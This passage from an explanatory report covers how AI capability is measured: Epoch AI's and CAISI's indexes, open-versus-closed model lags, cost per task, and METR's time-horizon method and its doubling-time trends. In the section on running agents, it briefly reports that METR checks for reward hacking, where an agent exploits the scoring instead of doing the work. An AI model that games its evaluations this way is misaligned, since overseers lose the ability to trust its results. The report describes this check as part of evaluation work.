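C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models pass that difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same progress adds 20 points on one test and 47 on the other, so someone who followed only ARC-AGI would think AI was improving more than twice as fast as someone who followed only WeirdML would.

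The index is fairly robust to the choice of tasks because no single benchmark dominates it. Its ceiling is high, but it can't rank models that solve every test. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, so the index needs a steady supply of tests that the newest models can partly solve.

The main drawback of the index is that its values are hard to interpret. The formula fixes only differences, so Epoch AI had to choose a zero and a size for its points, which it did by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Because the zero is arbitrary, this does not mean that Fable 5.2 is 16% more capable than GPT-5, just as 174 degrees Fahrenheit is not 16% hotter than 150. The effect of a point on the odds of success also varies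 by benchmark. By the slopes above, a gain of 24 points multiplies the odds by about 150 on ARC-AGI and by about 7 on WeirdML. Epoch AI acknowledges that an index value is "an abstract number" by itself, and publishes curves that convert it to expected scores on particular benchmarks.

In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 126, which is 24 points below GPT-5. That gain took 29 months, and the next 24 points, from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, took 15. Progress became about twice as fast only if 24 points low on the scale represent as much progress as 24 points high on it, which is an assumption of the model rather than a finding. Scores for older models can also change when new data are added. In October 2025, Epoch AI described a gap of about 7 points as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in the May 2026 data those two models are less than 3 points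 apart.

AI capability has no natural unit, so METR's time horizon measures it by how long tasks take humans. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe this as item-response theory with an external scale. They see the Epoch index as making the opposite trade-off, using more tests but producing results that are harder to interpret.

One number also can't show what a model is good at. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a single scale of difficulty can't explain why some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI, and fits four separate skills instead. Epoch AI addresses the problem by computing separate indexes for particular domains. On its cyber index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. An index of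 general capability would probably have shown a smaller jump.

### CAISI's version, with the conditions fixed

Epoch AI has to use many scores as others report them. Its June 2026 cyber index drew on leaderboards, published charts and developers' own reports, which used different scoring rules. Most of the tests measured the average success rate of single attempts, but one of OpenAI's counted a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. Some differences between models on such an index may therefore reflect how testers ran and scored the tests.

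CAISI avoids this by running the tests itself. For its estimate of DeepSeek V4, it fitted the simple item-response model to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It weighted the domains equally and chose the benchmarks before seeing the results. Every task has the same slope, so a point means the same thing anywhere on the scale. A difference of 400 points means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task, the same ratio as in chess ratings. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. A briefing could include this comparison, though it is still abstract.

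CAISI runs every agent with the same scaffold, the standard one in Inspect, the British institute's testing software. It also limits how much text a model may process, measured in tokens, or word fragments. An agent rereads its whole history at each step, so a raw count would mostly measure rereading. CAISI therefore counts output tokens in full, each distinct input token at 23%, and all input tokens, including repeats, at 2%. A run with 200,000 output tokens, 500,000 distinct input tokens and 20 million total input tokens counts as 715,000 weighted tokens, which is within the one-million limit for the capture-the-flag tasks.

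Fixed conditions make models comparable, but Costa notes that scores at a fixed budget can understate some systems or put them in the wrong order. Under a tight limit, a model's score doesn't reflect how well it can use a longer run. Small choices in the wording of prompts also affect scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt recommended by the developer, Z.ai, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

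### Months behind the leader

A lag expresses a gap in capability as a length of time. Testers measure an open-weight model, find the closed model that performed equally well, and count the months between the two releases. Legislators can easily understand this measure. AISI describes the lag as time for people defending computer systems to prepare by using the strongest closed models before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

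The lag in months depends on how testers calculate it. Suppose the best closed models score 150 in month 0, 154 in month 4 and 160 in month 8, and an open model scores 153 in month 10. Its lag is six months if testers count from the first closed model that did at least as well, ten if they count from the last record it beat, and seven if they draw a straight line between those two scores and count from the point where it reaches 153. If the closed model of month 8 had scored 170 instead, all three lags would be the same, although the open model's score would be much further behind.

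This is close to what happened in 2026. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched February's Opus 4.6 on the institute's short cyber tasks, which put it four months behind. But in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the institute had seen, and the institute warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat them. The four-month figure does not reflect the gap CAISI measured on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview, a model only two months older, scored 57%.

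The time lag between open and closed models can stay constant at any rate of progress. If open models follow the same path as closed ones six months later, they will stay six months behind even if both start improving twice as fast, but the gap in capability will grow.

Published estimates for 2026 differ on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 matches closed models from six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index. For general capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in May 2026.

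| Open model | Whose figures | What the tests cover | Closed model it matched | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Simulated network attack | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
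| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Estimates of DeepSeek V4's lag range from two months to eight, most likely because they rely on different tests. DeepSeek selected the benchmarks in its own report, while CAISI included tests that no developer could have trained on. DeepSeek V4 was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and 34 points behind on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test. *How far behind are open models*, another LessWrong post, compared entirely separate sets of public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This may be why Epoch AI's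 estimate of the general lag is shorter than CAISI's.

Private tests can err the other way and overstate the lag, because testers often rent open models from hosting companies, and a badly configured copy performs worse than the original. CAISI guards against this by running the weights on its own servers and checking that it can reproduce some of the developer's published scores.

The measured lag also depends on the domain. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, compared with four months in general. Within cyber, the institute found open models further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, though it treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. CAISI's overall figure fell from eight months in May to six in July, but part of that drop may have occurred because the July benchmarks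 no longer included a test of abstract reasoning, an area where DeepSeek V4 had done badly.

The cyber gap has probably narrowed since 2025 on short tasks. Testers from two governments, using different tasks, both matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6, which implies a lag of four months, well below the institute's 2025 range of six to ten. On simulated attacks, however, the lag of nearly seven months is within that range, and DeepSeek V4 did worse. Barry's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 doesn't show that the gap has since widened, because the index behind it consists mostly of tests of building attacks rather than the full range of short tasks.

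The lag is even shorter when measured only by whether a model can do something at all. By that standard, GLM-5.3 was about five months behind Mythos Preview, which Fasano and colleagues describe as the first model able to build complete cyberattacks by itself. The lag on an index could still be longer, because GLM-5.3 may succeed much less often.

The same gap can look different in points than in months. The average gap in Epoch AI's May estimate was four months, or 8 index points. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

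### The price of a fixed result

The remaining candidate is the cost of a task that models can already do. If the task costs $100 this year and $10 next year, that is a tenfold improvement, and a fall from $10 to $1 is another. Everyone understands dollars, and the price can keep falling long after the success rate has reached 100%.

A cost comparison depends heavily on which models are compared. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, Britain's AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 cost $0.28, about 45 times less. This shows how much cheaper a given level of cyber skill had become since Opus 4.5 appeared five months earlier. In the US, CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model it picked for its similar ability and price per token. DeepSeek V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark, so it had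 little price advantage over the cheapest comparable product.

Prices also change for reasons unrelated to capability. A developer may sell below cost to win customers, and both governments base their figures on advertised prices. Testers can compare costs only on tasks that both models solve, which tend to be easier. Above all, a task has no price until some model can do it, so a cost series cannot show the arrival of a new capability.

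One possible unit of progress is the price of completing a fixed task. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users, for about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. Repeating the test with each new open-weight model would show how the price changes over time, and legislators could follow the trend without training in statistics.

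## Measuring the length of task a model can complete

METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, in human working time. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, a curve fitted to its results predicts that it will succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) adapts the item-response model by replacing each task's estimated difficulty with the logarithm of the time people need for it. These times don't depend on how models perform, so one model's results cannot change another's score, and METR can calculate each model's horizon separately. But the horizons are useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.

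### Choosing the tasks

The current version of the suite, 1.1, has 228 tasks. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks, and five from RE-Bench, a set of day-long research-engineering problems. The other 66 are small software actions that take a person less than a minute. Kwa and colleagues give these examples:

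| Human time | Task |
| --- | --- |
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from a list of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips |

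Each task comes with written instructions, any files it needs, and a program that scores the result. Automatic scoring makes it practical to run every task many times, but it rules out work that only a person can judge. Some programs give partial marks, and for those METR sets a pass mark.

A task also has to be one coherent piece of work. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems are not a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at the same time. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

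### Timing people

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and measures how long they take. They have about five years of experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others, and METR records their screens to prevent cheating. Each task typically gets about four attempts.

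METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If two people succeed, one in 30 minutes and the other in 120, the geometric mean is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes. The ordinary average is 75 minutes, which is 25% higher, and the gap is about the same in METR's real data. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because times on the same task tend to differ by multiples, and because it predicts AI success better.

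METR leaves out failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. Some contractors failed because they lacked the expertise or got bored, and the payment scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to an easier task. These reasons for failing don't apply to an AI agent. But leaving out the failures can make a hard task look short. If one person finishes in three hours and three others give up after six, METR records a three-hour task. The bias is probably worst for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed.

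Kwa and colleagues also calculated a horizon for the contractors, which was only about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers think this figure is artificially low, for the same reasons, but it shows how much a horizon can depend on test conditions.

Short tasks have a different problem. In 50 recordings that METR's staff watched, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

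METR has no valid timing for 29% of the tasks in version 1.1 and uses an expert's estimate instead. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that people were timed on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates, so the scale depends mostly on expert judgement for the strongest models.

### Running the agent

METR first tries a new model on a small development set. Staff use it to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures, such as a model misusing a tool because of how the scaffold describes it. They keep this set separate from the tasks they score to avoid tuning the scaffold to the test.

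They then start six independent runs of each task, more than a thousand in all. Afterwards, staff check whether the token limit was too low and whether the agent passed any tasks by reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. Staff use keyword searches and language models to flag suspicious runs and look for others by hand. Several reviewers then decide which results to change.

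The whole process takes at least one or two weeks, partly because the software breaks and staff have to restart runs. METR doesn't try to cover every important model, so a gap in its chart may only mean that staff didn't have time to test a model.

### From results to a horizon

For each model, METR fits a curve of this form:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time)

When time is measured in minutes, α is the model's log-odds of completing a one-minute task, because log₂(1) is zero. The log-odds fall by β each time the task length doubles.

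Similar tasks get less weight in the fit, because a model that can build a 3×3 crossword can probably build a 5×5 one too. METR (2026) weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine tasks therefore counts three times as much as a task that is the only one in its family, rather than nine times.

To find the horizon for a success probability p, METR solves the formula for time:

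log₂(horizon) = (α − log-odds of p) ÷ β

At a 50% success rate, the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80%, the odds are four to one, so the log-odds are about 1.39.

Suppose a model has α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. Its 50% horizon is 2^(4.2/0.6) = 2^7 = 128 minutes. Its 80% horizon is 2^((4.2 − 1.39)/0.6) ≈ 2^4.69, or about 26 minutes.

| Human time | Log-odds | Predicted success |
| --- | --- | --- |
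| 2 minutes | 3.6 | 97% |
| 8 minutes | 2.4 | 92% |
| 26 minutes | 1.39 | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 0.6 | 65% |
| 128 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | −0.6 | 35% |
| 512 minutes | −1.2 | 23% |

This model can complete two-hour tasks with 50% reliability and 26-minute tasks with 80% reliability, so two newspapers could report very different figures for the same model. A gap of this size is normal. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

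Because METR estimates only two numbers per model, the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. Suppose a new version of the model does better on day-long tasks and as well as before on short ones. The best-fitting curve becomes flatter, say with α = 3.3 and β = 0.45. The 50% horizon rises from 128 to 161 minutes, but the 80% horizon falls from 26 to 19, even though the model has not become worse at anything. One of the main contributors to the 2025 paper acknowledges this problem in METR (2026) and calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought".

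The 80% horizon also depends heavily on how a statistician treats differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length. A model might almost always succeed on a typical one-hour task but average only 75% across all one-hour tasks, because it always fails a few unusual ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Moss in which this distinction changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

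Even the 50% horizon is imprecise. METR estimates its uncertainty by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and runs, and refitting the curve each time. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, version 1.1 gives a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes (roughly 3 to 12 hours). Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because models tend to fail on the same tasks, but beating the previous record by 10% is very little evidence that a new model is better.

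### The March 2025 study

Kwa and colleagues first published the method in March 2025. They used 170 tasks: 97 from HCAST, seven from RE-Bench, and the 66 short software actions. They tested 13 models, from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released weeks before the paper.

METR wrote the short tasks so that it could measure early models. The shortest HCAST tasks take about a minute, and GPT-3 failed all of them, so it could not have been placed on the scale without easier tasks. GPT-2 could not run in the scaffold, so METR gave it zero on all the longer tasks, but it got 40% of the short ones right.

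The time a task takes humans was a good predictor of whether a model would succeed at it. METR's announcement of the study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported that the best models of the day succeeded almost every time on tasks that take humans less than four minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks that take them more than about four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

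Kwa and colleagues also read through failed runs to see what had changed. In more than a third of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, the agent kept repeating an action that didn't work. This explained only two of 32 failures by OpenAI's later model o1. Newer models were better at noticing a mistake and trying something else, which matters more the longer a task is.

The study appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later that year as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Adding "Software" to the title was a fair correction, since nearly all of the tasks involve software. Models have also improved a lot since then. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements, it warned that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

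### What a two-hour horizon means

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long a person would take to do the task, not how long an AI agent can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, because they type faster, look up less and often get the code right on the first try. An agent could also run all night and still have a short horizon if it kept failing at a task a person could do in ten minutes.

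The tasks used to measure time horizons cover a few technical fields and are much tidier than ordinary work, so an eight-hour horizon does not show that AI can handle a normal working day or do most jobs. Doubling the horizon also does not double the share of work that AI can take over. If an agent needs help half as often but its problems are more complicated each time, the person supervising it may save little time.

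The person timed to measure a task's length is new to the project, like a freelancer or someone in their first week. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by having contractors fix problems in METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. By those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer only 7 to 24 minutes, although the comparison covers just four problems.

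One of the four was adding simple comments to ten files. Maintainers did it in under five minutes, while a contractor took an hour and a half. AI agents failed in all 30 attempts. For models with horizons of up to 39 minutes, that is a surprisingly bad result judged by the maintainers' time, but not so surprising judged by the contractor's.

### Half of the tasks, or half of the time

A model with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks typically completes some of them every time, others never, and the rest only some of the time. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite (3 hours 34 minutes on version 1.1). On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

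If a model had an independent 50% chance of success on each run of a task, all six runs would have the same result only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that, across all of METR's data, the runs in 83% of sets either all succeeded or all failed. If runs were independent, the fitted curves would imply about 60%.

This matters to anyone who plans to let an agent try a task again. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results. Its chance of success on a single attempt at a randomly chosen task is then 50%. With two attempts, its chance of at least one success is 58%, compared with 75% if each attempt were an independent coin toss, and no number of attempts will raise it above 67%. But an agent that has succeeded once at a task has a better than 50% chance of succeeding again. The chance that both attempts succeed is 42%, compared with 25% for two coin tosses.

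The same pattern shows up in horizons. Zhao cites a finding that tasks have to be about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter for a model to have an even chance of succeeding in all four of four runs, rather than in a single run. If runs were independent and tasks of the same length were equally hard, a model with β = 0.6 would need tasks almost seven times shorter.

Some researchers have tried to infer from the curve how an agent's risk of failure changes as it works. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that the risk per minute of human time is constant, which would give each agent a half-life. In 2026 he concluded that the risk probably falls as the task goes on. Zhao shows that the curve doesn't determine how the risk changes. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and that the risk per minute is constant within every task. As tasks get longer, agents soon fail almost all the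 hard ones and the remaining successes come from the easy ones, so the overall success rate falls more and more slowly. The curve then looks as if the risk falls while an agent works, even though it is constant within every task.

The first hour of a two-hour task may also be harder than a one-hour task. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao asked for a series of steps and then for a series twice as long. Each time, the models made more mistakes on the same first steps in the longer version. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read, and the tasks were artificial, so the effect could be smaller or larger in real software work.

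### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

An 80% success rate is too low for a lot of work. If mistakes are costly and hard to spot, a company may want 98% or more before it hands a task to a model. The formula will produce a 99% horizon for any model, and it gives 38 seconds for the example above, but that number comes mostly from the shape of a curve fitted to much longer tasks.

METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths to measure a 99% horizon properly, which is more than it has in its whole suite. With fewer tasks, rare failures are hard to count. For example, a model that succeeds on 99% of tasks of a given length would pass all 30 about 74% of the time if METR tested it once on each of 30 such tasks. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time.

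Broken tasks would be an even bigger problem. If the scoring is wrong on 2% of tasks, a perfect model gets 98%, and METR would calculate a 99% horizon of zero for every model. The same errors have little effect on a 50% horizon. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. That seems plausible, but nobody has measured it.

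### Horizons in other kinds of work

In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Thomas Kwa and a colleague applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Where they had scores for individual tasks or difficulty levels, they fitted both the horizon and β. Where they had only an overall score, they assumed β was 0.6, the average on METR's own tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. They used a different method for Tesla's self-driving software.

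In mid-2025, horizons for science questions, maths contests and programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes, similar to those on METR's own suite. Horizons for operating a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they were growing at a similar rate. The designers of one of these tests attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so a model may have had a horizon of only a minute or two because it couldn't click accurately. The horizon for self-driving grew much more slowly, doubling about 0.6 times a year. These levels are now out of date, but they show that one model's horizons can differ by a factor of a hundred, so a horizon means little unless the kind of task is specified.

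A horizon is not meaningful for some kinds of task. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if β is below 0.25 for more than half of the models, because length then has too little to do with success. Questions about videos are an example. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these results gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, mostly because questions about long videos are not much harder than questions about short ones. To check whether irrelevant footage explained the weak relationship, METR ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions with labels for the relevant parts of the video. The length of those parts also had at most a very weak relationship with success.

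Video length differs from human time because a person can skip through a video. Human time can also mislead about how hard a task is for AI. Epoch AI points out that AI can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. In METR's own task suite, Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, although difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range.

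The most serious challenge comes from a study of ordinary office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of job tasks, keeping those that involve text and that a language model could plausibly help with. They had 41 models attempt examples of these tasks, and asked workers with experience of the job whether a manager would accept each result without edits. The workers said yes for 60% of the results.

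A tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which reduced the success rate by about 7 percentage points. The drop in log-odds was 0.08 per doubling of task length, less than a seventh of the 0.6 on METR's tasks and well below METR's cut-off of 0.25. In about half of the job families, from management to repair work, task length was not significantly related to success.

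A slope that flat produces absurd horizons. The line fitted to all models together gives a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of less than three seconds. The flat slope also turns small gains in success rate into large gains in horizon. A model that goes from 50% to 52% success on tasks of a given length roughly doubles its horizon, whereas on METR's tasks it would have to go from 50% to 65%.

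The two results can both be right. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the slope may depend on how many steps rely on the one before. A long debugging task has many such steps, and one mistake can ruin it, while a long report may just have more paragraphs. Measurement error probably also explains part of the difference, since the workers reported the task lengths themselves, and errors in those lengths would make the slope look flatter than it is. But only very large errors could explain the full sevenfold difference.

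A labour ministry that wants to know how AI is changing office work should therefore be wary of METR's time horizons, even if they describe software work well. METR suggests that a plain success rate may be more informative where longer tasks are not much harder for AI.

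## Estimating the rate of progress and whether it has changed

To estimate how fast models are improving, METR plots the time horizons of successive models against their release dates and fits a line. In January 2026, this gave a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These estimates imply that horizons were growing less than fourfold a year if measured from 2019, or about seventeenfold if measured from 2024.

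### From horizons to a doubling time

METR and Epoch AI usually fit the trend line only to models that set a record when they came out. Including a cheap model released in the same week as a record-setter would lower the line without adding information about the frontier. Counting only record-setters slightly favours models that score well by luck, because a lucky score can set a record that a better, later model fails to beat. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares this rule with three other ways of preparing the data. One of them spreads the gain between two records evenly over the days between them, so that frequent releases don't look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same with all four methods.

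The horizons then go on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × (release date in days)

METR chooses a and b by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The slope b is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b days, and capabilities grow over a year by a factor of 2^(365 ÷ doubling time).

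Two models are enough to estimate a doubling time. On METR's current task suite, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes. That is a 91-fold increase, or 6.5 doublings, in 986 days, which works out to one doubling every 151 days. METR's fitted line gives a doubling time of 131 days because it also uses the models in between.

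| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth per year | Time from 320 minutes to 167 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 196 days | 1.9 | 3.6-fold | 32 months |
| 131 days | 2.8 | 6.9-fold | 21 months |
| 89 days | 4.1 | 17-fold | 15 months |

The last column uses METR's landmark of a 167-hour horizon, which is about a month of working time. Small changes in a short doubling time have large effects. For example, cutting the doubling time from 131 days to 89 more than doubles the yearly growth factor.

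### The January 2026 revision

METR's figures come from a revision in which it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to cheat on. It then measured 14 models again. The table gives the doubling times in days, with 95% confidence intervals where METR published them.

| Models released since | Old suite | New suite |
| --- | --- | --- |
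| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though most of the models were the same as before. METR describes this as 20% faster progress. The number of doublings per year rises by 26%, and the yearly growth factor rises from 4.6 to 6.9.

The trend line became steeper because the estimated horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the estimate for the November 2023 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11%.

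METR had also switched testing software, so it ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with one and 119 with the other, and the other two models' horizons differed by even less. The main causes are therefore the tasks and some random noise. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty than the old ones, which it calls a natural result of updating a suite without rigid selection criteria.

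The estimate for the whole period since 2019 didn't change with the new suite, but this is weak evidence that it is robust. METR never ran GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so it kept their old time horizons, and these early points strongly constrain the slope of the trend line.

### What the confidence intervals cover

METR gets these intervals from the same resampling it uses for individual horizons. For the period since 2023, the doubling-time interval of 107 to 161 days corresponds to yearly growth of 4.8-fold to 10.6-fold.

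The interval shows how much the estimate would vary if METR had used a different set of similar tasks. The new estimate of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. This is only limited reassurance because, as METR points out, the two suites share 155 tasks, so their results should be closer together than results from two unrelated suites.

The intervals also don't account for errors in the human time for each task, which is sometimes only an estimate, or for the choice of start date and of a straight-line fit. METR published no interval for the period since 2024, when growth was fastest.

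### Where the line starts

On the new suite, GPT-4 hardly improved during 2023, going from 3.5 minutes in March to 3.6 in November. A trend line that starts in March includes this flat stretch, so it rises more slowly than one that starts in November. Calculated from only the first and last models, the doubling time up to Opus 4.5 falls from 151 days to 116 when the March model is left out, and the yearly growth factor rises from 5.3 to 8.9.

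Starting the trend later also gives the newest model more influence on the estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes. Opus 4.5, released nine months later, was 2.4 doublings ahead, which implies a doubling time of 113 days. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. At the low end the doubling time would be 182 days, close to the old seven-month trend, and at the high end it would be 76 days. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this interval suggests, but nine months is too short to establish an acceleration.

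Such errors matter much less over a long period. At a doubling time of 196 days, horizons doubled between 12 and 13 times from GPT-2 in early 2019 to Opus 4.5. If METR had overestimated the last horizon by a factor of two, the doubling time calculated from the first and last models would be about 213 days instead. This is why a January 2026 note from METR calls the slope of the long-run trend one of the most important numbers to estimate, and puts less weight on the exact horizon of any model. Most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, and the note also relays a warning from METR researcher Tom Cunningham that a systematic error in those estimates could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

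Averaging over a long period can hide changes in pace. When Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025, they found little sign of acceleration, as growth since 2023 was within 11% of the rate since 2019. Ten months later, with new models and revised tasks, the rate since 2023 was about 50% higher than the rate since 2019.

No start date for a trend is correct for every purpose. Someone who picks one after seeing the chart can report growth of 3.6-fold or 17-fold a year, so the choice needs a reason that doesn't come from the chart, such as a known change in how developers train models.

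### Equal multiples and equal steps

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on all 228 tasks and 26 models by replacing the straight line with a flexible curve:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ human time)

Here α is the model's ability and f is a curve that is the same for all the models and can take almost any shape as long as it never falls. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

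To check that the curve wasn't just fitting noise, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each method to four groups and predicted results on the fifth. The flexible curve did better on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. Some of those models' new horizons fell outside METR's original intervals. For the strongest models, the methods gave nearly the same results.

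The flat stretch appears to have little effect on the estimated growth rate, although the frontier crossed it between 2023 and early 2025, where the apparent acceleration begins. On that stretch, a small gain in ability multiplies a model's horizon. But METR fits a straight line, which can't follow the flat stretch, and each model's result depends on all the tasks, which take from seconds to many hours. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities from their own model, suitably rescaled, the points were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996).

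METR's chart seems to be a good chart of ability with a slightly wrong axis label. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth, and note that the fits never use release dates, so the method can't have built in the trend. Their result is more worrying for extrapolation, because the tasks stop at about 30 hours and there is no particular reason to expect difficulty to keep rising at the same rate beyond that.

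### Modelling choices for the strongest models

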